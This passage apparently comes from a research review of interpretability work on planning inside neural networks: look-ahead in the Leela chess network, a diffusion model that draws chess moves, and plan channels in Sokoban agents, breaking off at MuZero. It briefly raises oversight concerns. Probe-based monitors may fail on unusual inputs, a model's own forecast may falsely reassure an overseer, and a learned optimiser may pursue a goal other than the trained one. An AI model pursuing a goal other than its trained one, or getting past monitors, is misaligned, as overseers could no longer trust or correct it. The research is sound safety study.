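The filtering also raised the share of puzzles whose first and second moves land on the same square, as in the knight sacrifice, from 47% to 83%. Sacrifices are apparently hardest for the small network. On the remaining 17% of the filtered puzzles, all the effects are weaker. Most keep the same form, but the result for L12H12 reverses, and zeroing its other 4,095 weights does more damage than zeroing the one from the third target to the first. The headline numbers therefore apply better to sacrifices than to tactics in general.

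### Further ahead and in other puzzles

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same network and separated the puzzles by type. Each type's name numbers the target squares in the order they first appear, so the knight sacrifice, with targets g6, g6 and h4, is a 112 puzzle. Patching attention heads gave different results for each type of three-move puzzle.

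| Type | Where the moves land | Heads with the clearest effect |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | Opponent captures on the first target, then the solver lands elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 111 | All three moves land on one square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | Solver's second move lands where the opponent has just landed | None stands out |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | None stands out |

L12H12 also has more influence when the line ends in checkmate. In longer puzzles without a checkmate, a neighbouring head, L12H17, carries more of the information from the third target to the first. So the look-ahead mechanism is probably several mechanisms, each suited to particular kinds of tactic.

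Patching the target square of the fifth move, the solver's third turn, affected the first move in most types of puzzle. The effect was strong in 11223 puzzles, moderate in 11234 and barely visible in 11233. Cruz noticed that the same ordering applies to the third move. A future target matters most when the two moves before it both landed on the same other square, less when all three squares differ, and least when the opponent has just landed on it. In 11223 puzzles, L12H12 carries information straight from the fifth target to the first. The network thus seems to respond to how the squares relate to one another rather than how many moves away they are. L12H12 doesn't follow this rule in some puzzles, such as 12334 and 12344.

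The evidence that the network represents future moves extends to about the seventh move of a line. On 1123456 puzzles, the accuracy of Cruz's probes fell with each successive move by the solver, and for the seventh move it was only slightly better than on an untrained network. Patching the seventh move's target square had a small effect. Some of this decline may come from the labels, because Cruz required the network to favour the correct line only through the third move of the seven-move puzzles. The solution's seventh move may therefore not be one that the network would have played.

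The probes also bear on the opponent's missing reply. In 12345 puzzles, they identified the targets of the second and fourth moves with high accuracy, although patching those squares did little in any type of puzzle. The fourth move was harder to read than the fifth, which suggests that the network represents the opponent's moves less directly than its own. Information about the reply is present, then, but neither study shows that the network uses it. (Cruz also tested positions with two good lines, to see whether the network considers both.)

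### An image model that draws its moves

Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) used a much more demanding baseline, and a very different network, in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*. They fine-tuned an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-2.1, to play chess by marking its moves on a picture of the board. The model receives the picture and returns it with the source square of its move tinted blue and the target square tinted red. It is a diffusion model, so it starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image remains. Its training images showed only the next move, so training did not require it to represent the opponent's reply or its own follow-up.

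The researchers took activations from four depths in the network at three stages of the drawing and averaged them to get one vector per square. One linear probe then ranked the squares by how likely they were to belong to the opponent's reply, and another ranked them for the solver's follow-up. They left out the squares of the earlier moves, because a probe could otherwise succeed by finding the tinted squares. They trained the probes on 20,000 puzzles and tested them on 3,679.

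The scores below are average precision, which reaches 100% when the squares of the true move come first in every ranking.

| Input to the probe | Opponent's reply | Solver's follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Description of the board | 32.1% | 38.0% |
| Description of the board and the true first move | 40.9% | 41.4% |
| Activations before fine-tuning on chess | 39.2% | 39.0% |
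| Activations after fine-tuning | 47.8% | 47.1% |

The probes could have achieved most of their performance without the chess training. Probes given a description of the board plus the first move come within 7 points of those using the fine-tuned activations for the reply, and within 6 for the follow-up. Both gaps are well outside the margin of error. The probes could also read the future moves at the first step of the drawing, when the image is still pure noise, so they weren't relying on a half-finished picture of the move.

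These figures aren't comparable with Leela's 92%, because the models, puzzles and measures all differ. But they do show how much the choice of baseline matters. The gain for the reply is 7 points over the baseline probe, but would be 45 over chance. Even those 7 points may not come from encoded future moves. The baseline probe is linear and cannot combine the positions of several pieces, so the fine-tuned activations might help just by encoding, for instance, which pieces are under attack.

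The labels are also less closely tied to the model's behaviour than in the Leela study. The version that Razlighi and colleagues probed finds the right first move in only about a third of test puzzles, and they did not restrict the probes to those puzzles. The decoded "reply" is therefore often a response to a move that the model was not going to make. They also did not intervene on the decoded moves to test whether the drawing depends on them.

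A companion video model was trained on videos showing the whole line of play, so after choosing a move it draws the resulting board and then the reply it predicts from the opponent. When its first move was correct, the reply it drew was the opponent's best in 51.4% of puzzles. When its first move was wrong, this fell to 28.6%, and the reply it drew left the model's side with winning chances 35.9 percentage points higher than the best reply would have. An overseer who checked a move against the model's own forecast would therefore tend to be falsely reassured when the move was a mistake.

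### Look-ahead or learned patterns?

A reader commenting on Jenner and colleagues' post about their work suggested that Leela might instead recognise patterns that span several moves. Early in training, the network might learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, g8 is covered and a rook can reach the h column. It would later learn that the sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. Such a network would need information about h4 to tell whether the pattern applies, so patching h4 would damage its choice of move, as it does in the experiment.

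The two networks would behave differently in unfamiliar positions. Suppose a bishop can block the checkmate, but no training game included such a bishop. The pattern-matching network would still sacrifice the knight. A network that followed the line move by move would reach the position with the rook on h4, apply what it learned about bishops in training, and calculate that the king escapes checkmate.

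The lead author replied that these are two ends of a spectrum. A network could learn the knight pattern on those exact squares, its mirror image, rook checkmates along any column, or traps that catch a queen instead of a king. Leela is probably somewhere in the middle. The lead author gave most weight to the attention heads, since they work across a wide range of positions, which a collection of separate patterns would not explain. Cruz's results support this up to a point, because L12H12 responds to similar arrangements of squares at different distances into the future. But the head also depends heavily on the type of tactic, and Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

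Behavioural tests of other networks give mixed evidence. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports that a chess transformer with 9 million parameters, trained to play without search, was rated 2054 in ordinary chess but only 1539 when the starting positions of the pieces were shuffled. A network that mainly calculated ahead should lose fewer points. But this network is far smaller than Leela's, and shuffling affects the opening most, where long forced lines are less common.

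Razlighi and colleagues changed a single piece in each test puzzle. Their main image model, trained on three million puzzles, kept its original move in 82.3% of cases where that move was still best and in 35.3% where another had become best. Copying the move from the most similar training position gave 36.2% and 32.1%, so the model isn't just recalling positions. But its accuracy was about the same on puzzles where the chess engine Stockfish had to search six to nine moves deep to find the answer (37.9%) as on those where it had to search ten to thirty (39.3%). A network with a fixed number of layers cannot follow thirty moves one after another as easily as six, so in the deepest puzzles it is probably choosing a promising first move without working out how the line ends.

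The Leela experiments support a claim about a narrow set of positions. Jenner and colleagues say that the mechanisms they found are much rarer in random positions, and that much of the network's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones. They also limited their dataset to difficult tactical puzzles that the network solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior (2025)* repeats their analyses on puzzles in which the network finds the right move partway through its layers and then drops it.

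All of these probes test for moves, not for the positions that the moves lead to. Jenner and colleagues first considered probing for future boards, but it was unclear what the label should be. The network might represent the single most likely future board, the probability of each plausible one, or a separate board for each move it could make, and a linear probe trained for one of these could miss the others. In chess, the present board and the moves together determine every later board, but a network can represent the moves without having computed those boards. Similarly, the robot's activations can contain "right, right" and nothing about the vase.

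## Does a Sokoban agent represent where it will push the boxes?

An agent's moves are easier to tell apart from their effects in Sokoban than in chess. The player walks around an eight-by-eight grid of walls and open squares and has to push four boxes onto four targets. Stepping onto a box's square pushes the box one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box is in the way, nothing moves. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there.

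Some of these irreversible mistakes earn an immediate reward. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 more for completing the level, and it loses 0.01 points per step. Suppose one target lies at the entrance to a dead-end corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing a nearby box onto the first target earns a point immediately, but it blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. An agent that avoids this has either learned to recognise such traps or worked out what the push would lead to.

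### Better play with time to think

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the network used in most of this research. Each layer has a memory laid out like the board, with a separate list of numbers (32 in the Sokoban agents) for each position. The layer updates each list using the lists at that position and its neighbours, together with a summary of the whole grid. DRC(3,3) has three of these layers and runs the whole stack three times per move, with each run called a tick. The memory carries over between moves, so the network can continue a computation it began several moves earlier.

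The network has no built-in transition model, and its training is model-free. Even so, after a billion training steps it solved 99% of unseen levels of ordinary difficulty. I2A, an agent that plans with an explicit model of its environment, solved 84% under the same conditions.

Guez and colleagues also made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board doesn't change during these steps, so the agent gains only extra computation. It solved about 5% more of the medium levels, the ones a smaller DRC had failed ten times. A simpler recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory didn't improve. They treated planning as a property of behaviour, and this was one of their tests for it. They left open what the network computes in the extra time.

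Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, replicated the result and released their network. Six extra steps raised its success on medium levels from 76.6% to 81.3%, although it also failed 2.2% of levels that it had solved without them. Early in a level, the agent often walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step lowers its reward. When they made it stand still for six steps first, about 75% of these early circles disappeared, which suggests that the agent had been circling to gain time.

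### Two labels for every square

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of unseen ordinary levels. They expected any plan inside it to follow the layout of the board, so they defined two labels for each square:

- The *agent approach direction* is the side from which the agent will next enter the square, or "never" if it won't enter it again.
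- The *box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't do so again.

Take a single row in which the agent walks right three times and pushes a box onto a target.

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | agent | empty | box | empty | target |
| Agent approach | never | from the left | from the left | from the left | never |
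| Box push | never | never | right | right | never |

The approach labels, which predict only the agent's movement, are the same for squares 2 and 4. The push labels differ because a box will pass over square 4 but not square 2. Square 4 is empty now, so a correct push label there predicts an effect of the agent's actions, namely that a box will be on that square.

Neither label specifies when anything will happen. The box label also can't distinguish a prediction of where the box will go from an intention to push it there, since a legal push in Sokoban always moves the box one square in the direction of the push. Sokoban has no equivalent of the steel vase, with which the robot could take the same route and get a different outcome.

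### Reading one square at a time

The probes are linear and very small. A 1x1 probe receives the 32 numbers stored at one position in one layer and scores the five possible labels, so it has 32 × 5 = 160 parameters. A 3x3 probe also receives the numbers at the eight surrounding positions and has 1,440 parameters. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. The baseline probes had the same design but received the contents of the squares instead of the network's activations.

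The correct label for most squares is "never", so a probe could reach high accuracy without finding a single push. Bush and colleagues therefore scored each label separately with F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For the label "right", precision is the share of the probe's "right" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true "right" squares that the probe identifies. Macro F1 is the average of the five labels' F1 scores, weighting each equally. The results below are averages of the scores that Bush and colleagues report for each label.

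| Input to the probe | Agent approach, 1x1 | Agent approach, 3x3 | Box push, 1x1 | Box push, 3x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation (baseline) | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The 1x1 baseline is easy to beat because the contents of one square reveal little about the rest of the level. The 1x1 probe on the activations also takes only one position as input, and with 160 parameters it can't work out a route across the board, so the network must have brought the relevant information to that position. Widening the probes to 3x3 doubles the baseline's scores but adds at most 0.08 to the others, which suggests that the network stores most of the information about a square at the matching position.

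Bush and colleagues also trained linear probes, with 10,240 parameters, to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from a layer's entire memory. These probes did only slightly better than the same probes trained on the observation. The network apparently organizes information about the agent's future by location on the board, not as a list of moves such as "left, left, up". An experimenter who tested only for action sequences might have concluded that the agent represents little of its future.

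### How the decoded plan develops

Applying a 1x1 probe to every position produces a map of arrows. On most boards the arrows form routes from boxes to targets, though these routes often contain mistakes. The box routes contain fewer mistakes than the agent's own route, and most of the mistakes disappear in later ticks.

During the first few moves, some routes on the maps also grow forward from a box while others grow backward from a target, until the two meet. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a standard method that works from the start and the goal at once. Several routes can also grow during the same tick. They show five hand-built levels for each pattern, which is enough to establish that the patterns occur but not how often.

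An experiment with 1,000 episodes gives better evidence for gradual computation. The agent stood still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The researchers compared the decoded map at each tick with what the agent later did, and macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both labels. The board stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the network's computation.

Bush and colleagues also built corridor levels like the one described above, in which a push that earns an immediate point seals off another box. The agent needed more time when the corridor was longer. It solved at least half of the levels with no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two extra steps at 10 squares, and three at 14. In the examples they show, the decoded path grows backward from the far box during these steps. When it reaches the corridor's entrance, the plan changes and the agent pushes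 the nearby box out of the way. A network that recognised the trap from its general appearance would have no obvious reason to need more time for a longer corridor.

The representations appear at about the same stage of training that the agent begins to benefit from thinking time. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million, trained new probes on each copy, and counted how many more medium levels each copy solved when given five extra steps to think. Copies whose plans the probes decoded more accurately benefited more. This is weaker evidence than the corridor experiment, because many abilities improve together early in training.

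### Rerouting the agent and the boxes

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses these representations by adding a probe's vector for a label, which consists of 32 weights, to the 32 numbers stored at a position. They used two types of level. For each type, they designed 25 levels and rotated and reflected them to make 200. In the first type, the agent can reach the boxes by a short or a long route. In the second, three boxes are next to targets and the fourth can be pushed to its target by a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route and a direction vector to the first square of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length.

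| Layer changed | Agent route, probe vectors | Agent route, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent-route result is stronger numerically, but a vector at a fork in the path could simply steer the agent one way without being part of any longer plan. The box result is better evidence of a plan. To push a box down, the agent has to walk around to the square above it, and the vectors don't specify how. They also mark only the first push of the long route, so the network has to produce the rest of the route itself.

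The box result is also less secure. In layer 1, the probe vectors beat the random ones by only 25 points, and the random vectors' success varied widely between sets. The evidence is much clearer in layer 3, where the gap was more than 76 points.

Leaving out the "never" vectors reduced success much more for the agent's route than for the box's. So steering the agent seems to depend largely on marking squares to avoid, while steering a box seems to depend more on the direction.

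Another experiment used 200 corridor levels that the agent always fails without extra time. In one version, the researchers added a vector at the corridor's mouth that marked the agent as stepping into the corridor but contained no instruction about the nearby box. Adding it in layer 2 was highly effective at getting the agent to solve the levels, which requires moving that box out of the way. The network seems to have combined "the agent will walk through here" with the fact that a box there would block it. This is closer to using a predicted consequence than simply following a marked route would be. A vector for the box's direction did no better than a random one in layer 2 but worked well in layer 3, so the two layers may have different roles.

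A later version of the paper by Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, written in parallel with Bush and colleagues' study, reports similar probes on a different DRC(3,3). They tested interventions on 24,000 examples from difficult benchmark levels and criticised Bush and colleagues' 200 levels as toys. The box vectors influenced the agent much more than the agent-path vectors did, the reverse of Bush and colleagues' result. They concluded that the agent follows its box plan when it has one and uses its path plan as a secondary guide. That would reconcile the two studies, because Bush and colleagues' first type of level offers two paths to the same boxes, and the box plan doesn't determine which one to take.

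### Other networks and another game

The DRC's grid-shaped memory suits Sokoban unusually well, so Bush and colleagues repeated the tests on a ResNet, a network with 24 blocks of layers and no memory between moves. Probes for box pushes improved until about the tenth block and probes for the agent's path until about the sixteenth, so the network may work out where the boxes should go before it works out how to walk there. Steering worked best in the first block, where the probes were less accurate than in later blocks. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues obtained an F1 score of 84.5% for box directions in their own ResNet, similar to the score for their DRC, so recurrence is not necessary for this kind of representation.

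The evidence from Mini PacMan, in which an agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it, is much weaker. Bush and colleagues found little sign of the original approach label in a DRC trained on this game. After some experimentation, they could decode which squares the agent would visit within the next 16 steps. They describe these results as very preliminary and report no steering. This label covers only the agent's movement, not where the ghosts will go, so the Mini PacMan results include no counterpart to the box label.

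### Does the agent evaluate its plans?

The probes are evidence that the agent forms plans, and the steering experiments are evidence that it acts on them. Bush and colleagues' definition of planning also requires the agent to evaluate its plans, and the evidence for that is mostly examples.

In one of them, the decoded plan first sends a box down a short corridor, where the box would block the agent from reaching the side it needs to push from next. Within a few ticks, a longer, workable route replaces the short one. In other examples, the plan initially sends two boxes to the same target, then redirects one to a free target. The researchers also changed levels during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the agent replaced the route in all five examples shown. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it changed its plan in three of five.

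Evaluating plans would produce these changes, but so could a simpler process in which routes spread from square to square, fade at obstacles and compete when two reach the same target. Bad routes would often disappear without the network computing the outcome of a whole plan or comparing it with another. Bush and colleagues selected the examples and built the levels for clarity, so their results don't measure how often the agent drops or keeps a bad plan.

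Garriga-Alonso and colleagues looked for evidence that their network assigns values to competing plans. A probe on a layer's entire memory explained at least 97.7% of the variance in the agent's own value estimate. They think the probe worked mainly by counting the squares that the agent would step on. Probes on single squares explained 41% to 79%, and they saw no pattern of different values for different plans on visual inspection. In one level, their agent also tries indefinitely to put two boxes onto the same target, a simple failure that evaluating plans ought to prevent.

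The corridor experiments suggest that the agent can change a plan because of a distant obstacle, and the definition doesn't require a numerical value for each plan. The agent sometimes evaluates its plans if dropping an unworkable route counts as evaluation. The study hasn't shown that the agent predicts where a whole plan leads and chooses it for that reason, which a stricter meaning of evaluation would require. Deciding between these accounts requires finding out how the network's weights extend and remove routes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes this kind of mechanism for the network that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues released.

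## How does the Sokoban network compute where a push will lead?

To work out where a push leads, a network needs weights that encode how a pushed box moves. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, looked for such weights in the DRC(3,3) network that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues had released. A revised version appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The paper gives the most detailed account so far of how a trained agent computes the consequences of its actions, although it leaves parts of the network unexplained.

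The network's design makes such an account feasible. It has only about 1.3 million weights, and outside its final stage it relies mostly on *kernels*. A kernel is a small grid of weights that computes a new number for a square from the numbers on that square and its neighbours. The network applies each kernel to every square on the board, so a kernel acts as a general rule rather than a memory of one level.

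### Path channels

Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A *channel* is one of these numbers taken across all the squares, so it works like a map of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels in the three layers by hand.

| Group | Channels | What activity on a square marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave the square in the channel's direction |
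| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave the square in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future movement in any of several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move, either on its own square or on every square |
| Entities | 8 | A target or, in some channels, a box or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

The first three groups are the 59 *path channels*, which together hold the plan. If a box-right channel is active on an empty square, the network is set to push a box right from that square once one arrives. (Some channels mark moves with negative numbers, but the logic is the same.)

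To check the labels, the researchers fitted two linear regressions to each channel's activity. One used only the current board, and the other also used the later movements of the boxes and the agent. Adding these later movements raised the average correlation from 0.21 to 0.66 for box-movement channels, but only from 0.71 to 0.77 for entity channels. The current-board regression is a weak baseline, though, because it uses the contents of one square at a time, like Bush and colleagues' 1x1 baseline.

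Sometimes the network plans for one box to cross a square moving right and another to cross it later moving down. It keeps the first push in a short-term channel and the second in a long-term one. In the case Taufeeque and colleagues traced, the short-term channel for "right" inhibits the short-term channel for "down" on that square. Once the first box has moved on, the inhibition ends and the long-term channel passes "down" to the short-term one. The short-term channels predict box movements over the next ten steps with an AUROC above 0.95, and the long-term channels extend this to about 50 steps. Bush and colleagues' label records only the next push off each square, so a probe trained on it would miss the second push.

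### Extending a path by one square

The network begins a plan with kernels that respond to the picture of the board. These kernels add activity to the path channels around the boxes, the targets and the agent, giving each a short piece of path. Other kernels, called *plan extension kernels*, then lengthen the pieces.

Write $p_d(x)$ for the activity of the channel for pushes in direction $d$ on square $x$, and $x+d$ for the next square in that direction. Leaving out the gates that control how much each sum changes the memory, the kernels do roughly the following:

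$$p_d(x+d) \leftarrow p_d(x+d) + w\,p_d(x) \qquad \text{(forward)}$$

$$p_d(x) \leftarrow p_d(x) + w'\,p_d(x+d) \qquad \text{(backward)}$$

$$p_{d'}(x+d) \leftarrow p_{d'}(x+d) + u\,p_d(x) \qquad \text{(turn)}$$

A box that the agent pushes right from square 3 lands on square 4, and the agent may then push it right again. The forward kernel therefore carries "right" from square 3 to square 4. The backward kernel carries "right" from square 4 to square 3, because a box that the plan needs to leave square 4 to the right could have arrived by a push to the right from square 3. The turn kernel allows for a different direction $d'$ after the box lands. Its weight $u$ is much smaller than $w$, so paths tend to continue straight.

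Taufeeque and colleagues describe the kernels as part of a transition model because of this one-square shift. The network learned how a push changes a box's position, although its training was model-free and did not include predicting positions.

It is only a part, because the network has no unified representation of the board's state and treats each box separately. The extension kernels alone therefore don't explain how an agent avoids blocking one box with another, as Bush and colleagues' agent did in the corridor levels.

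### Choosing between two routes

In one test level, a box can reach its target by two equally good routes, either down and then right or right and then down. The network runs three ticks per step, numbered 0 to 2, and settles on one route within a few ticks.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Step 0, tick 1 | Pieces of both routes are visible. On the box's square, "down" and "right" are about equally active. |
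| Up to step 1, tick 1 | The kernels extend the pieces forward from the box and backward from the target, and take them around the corners. |
| Step 1, tick 2 | On the box's square, "down" suppresses "right". |
| Up to step 2, tick 1 | The extension kernels carry this choice along the paths, and down-then-right becomes the stable plan. |

The suppression comes from kernels that connect the short-term channels for different directions. On each square, each direction strengthens itself and weakens the others, so a small lead grows until only one direction stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. When they set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. Long-term channels don't take part in this competition, so the network can keep a later plan for a square without disturbing the current one.

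The network chose "down" over "right" because the weights that reinforce "down" happen to be slightly stronger. The choice did not depend on the routes themselves, but this does no harm in this level because they are equally good.

### Backing out of a dead end

The extension rule alone would run paths through walls. The network prevents this by adding negative activity where a path meets an obstacle. The extension kernels spread negative activity just as they spread positive activity, so a blocked path fades starting at the blocked end.

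In one level of 20 by 20 squares, a path growing backward from the target reaches a junction where it can continue straight or turn. It continues straight because the weights for going straight are larger, then hits a wall, turns and hits another wall. By then the network has reached step 5, tick 1. Negative activity from the second wall spreads back along the path and weakens the straight branch at the junction, and the other branch starts to grow. Twelve ticks later, the new branch has connected with the path coming from the box.

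To test this explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activity at the second wall to be positive. The network no longer backed out, and the plan in its channels ran through the wall.

This mechanism would explain many of the cases in which Bush and colleagues saw a decoded route disappear at an obstacle and another replace it. It does not compare whole plans, but it still responds to consequences, since the route disappears because a push would drive the box into a wall.

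The network must also turn the box's path into a path for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand on the square above it, so one kernel copies activity from a box-down channel to an agent-down channel one square higher. The agent-movement channels also have extension kernels, which extend a path from the agent to the box. The next-action channels then pick out the move on the agent's square and spread it over the whole board, and the network's final stage turns it into an action.

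### Testing the mechanism

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing their memory should do more damage than erasing that of the other channels. At each step, the researchers replaced the activations of one group of channels with those the network computes from the previous observation alone, starting from a blank memory. This removed everything the group had built up over several steps.

| Channels erased | Fall in solve rate, relative to the intact network |
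|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

These falls are relative to the intact network's solve rate, which is 76.6% on medium levels. Erasing the path channels' memory lowers that rate to about 32%, and erasing the other channels' memory lowers it to about 69%. When the number of channels is held at 37, erasing the path channels' memory still has four times the effect.

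Taufeeque and colleagues also changed individual channels to make the agent move differently. They compared the results with those of the probes in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), the later version of the paper by Garriga-Alonso and colleagues.

| What the researchers changed | Box movement | Agent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Path channels | 86.3% ± 2.1 | 53.2% ± 2.1 |
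| Activations along the probe's direction | 82.5% ± 2.5 | 20.7% ± 0.7 |

An attempt counted as successful if the researchers could get the agent to make any one of the alternative moves. Without this allowance, the probes' average scores were only 49.3% for boxes and 7.1% for the agent. The researchers added the allowance because the network often did not push a box against a wall if the box would have to come away from the wall later. The network may have been taking the consequences of the push into account. It may also have failed to make the push because the researchers edited only one square, and the plan on the other squares contradicted the edit.

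The channels' advantage is clear for agent movement but not for box movement, where the margins of error overlap. The score of 53.2% may understate the agent-movement channels' influence, since they affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included cases where it was pushing one. Changing the next-action channels worked about 99% of the time, but these channels are so close to the output that we learn little about planning from this.

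The mechanism also predicts where the network should fail. Activity weakens as it spreads, and paths longer than about 10 to 15 squares fade before they connect. In zig-zag levels, where the only route winds back and forth across the board, the network succeeded on boards up to 15 by 15 and failed on larger ones however long it had to think. If fading is the cause, stronger kernels should help. Multiplying the kernel weights by 1.2 enabled the network to solve zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25, and strengthening them in the same way solved a 40-by-40 version of the backtracking level. (The researchers had to replace the network's final stage with a small probe for the next action, because that stage accepts only boards of the original size.)

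The network could solve larger boards when its weights were increased by a fifth. This is strong evidence that it passes a signal from square to square, because we would not expect the same change to help a network that had memorised routes, like the hypothetical table of starting squares for the hall with two exits.

Four networks trained from other random seeds have similar channels and extension kernels. Each has between 21 and 28 box-movement channels, counted automatically as those that predict future movement with an AUROC above 0.95. Most of these networks also show the winner-takes-all pattern clearly. But the evidence for them comes from their weights and from averages over many kernels. Even in the main network, most individual kernels between box-down channels don't have the tidy pattern that appears in the average.

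### What the probes had picked up

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes found a representation that predicts the plan but is not quite the one the network uses. The probes gave weight to the path channels, but also to other channels whose activity only correlates with the plan. Belinkov described this weakness: probes are trained to predict accurately, whether or not the network uses the information.

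The difference appears when an experimenter shifts the activations along the probe's direction. Part of the shift then goes into channels that don't drive the plan, and may disrupt whatever those channels do. The difference doesn't show up in accuracy, since Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that individual channels predicted moves about as well as linear probes that could use all the channels.

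A weak steering result is therefore poor evidence that a network doesn't use the information a probe has decoded. Steering with the agent-movement probe scored 20.7%, but changing the channels themselves more than doubled the effect, so the low score doesn't show that the network hardly uses its plan for the agent's path. If a probe used for monitoring relies partly on correlated channels, it could be accurate on ordinary levels but fail on unusual ones, where those channels no longer vary with the plan.

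The two sets of scores come from different experiments, so the choice of examples or the strength of the intervention may explain some of the gap. Channels are also unusually convenient units to study in this network, perhaps because its gates act on each channel separately. In a network that spreads each feature over many activations, researchers can't simply replace a probe with a channel.

### Is path activity an action value?

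Taufeeque and colleagues believe that path activity resembles an action value as well as recording a plan. Targets add positive activity and obstacles add negative activity, the kernels spread both along a path, and the network selects the strongest direction on each square. An agent that used action values to choose its pushes would go through similar steps.

Path activity doesn't fall with a route's length the way the route's value does. In training, this agent lost 0.1 points for every step, so if two routes both solve a level and one takes four more steps, its undiscounted value is 0.4 lower. The network usually takes the shorter route anyway, because a shorter path needs fewer ticks to connect a box with a target, and the network tends to follow whichever path connects first.

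The researchers separated the effect of path length from that of arrival time in a level with one short and one long route. They set the network's initial memory to contain both paths, each two squares short of the target. The longer path reached the target with stronger activity, and the network chose it.

An experimenter who read path activity as expected reward would therefore get some cases wrong. The activity could equally measure how well a push fits into a connected route, which is closer to feasibility than to value. Taufeeque and colleagues base their argument on what the activity does inside the network, not on a measured match with later rewards. They describe these differences themselves, and in the conference talk *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* they claim only "sort of a value function". Length may still influence the network's separate output, an estimate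 of future reward, which they think the network computes by counting active squares in the path channels.

### Is the network a learned optimiser?

The researchers' boldest claim is that the network is a real example of a *mesa-optimiser*, Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 term for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. Such systems interest safety researchers because the goal a system learns could differ from the one its developers trained it for. Taufeeque and colleagues present the missing step cost as a harmless instance of such a difference.

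Whether the claim holds depends on what counts as search. Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 paper defined it as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. The paper concluded, with low confidence, that this network doesn't do it. The level with two routes now shows that the network can hold several partial plans at once, and the winner-takes-all kernels select between them. It remains doubtful that the network evaluates the plans' predicted outcomes, because the selection happens separately on each square and a built-in preference for "down" can decide it.

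One reply is that an optimiser doesn't need to score whole plans. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, spreads outward one square at a time and takes the first path that reaches the goal, without comparing the lengths of complete routes. Unlike the Sokoban network, though, it is guaranteed to find a shortest path. Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can switch the network to a different plan for reasons unrelated to which solution is best. They also don't know how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another.

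Calling the network an optimiser also suggests that an observer could predict its behaviour from its goal. This works on most levels of ordinary difficulty, because the network solves nearly all of them. But in the level with the preset paths, an observer who assumed the agent was minimising its steps would have predicted the wrong route.

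## What do agents with a built-in world model predict?

The DRC network learned its partial transition model within general-purpose weights. Other agents are built with a transition model as a separate component, so an observer knows where the predictions are and which action each one belongs to. It is less clear what the predicted states contain.

### How MuZero plans

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, an agent that reached superhuman strength in board games without access to their rules. It consists of three networks:

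$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The encoder $h$ turns the observations so far into a hidden state $s^0$. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and outputs a reward and the next hidden state. Applying $g$ repeatedly (*unrolling* it) gives a predicted state for each step of a sequence of actions. For any of these states, $f$ outputs a value and a *policy prior*, a first guess, expressed as probabilities, at how good each next action is.

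A tree search decides which sequences to unroll. Each simulation starts from the present state and repeatedly takes the action with the highest score:

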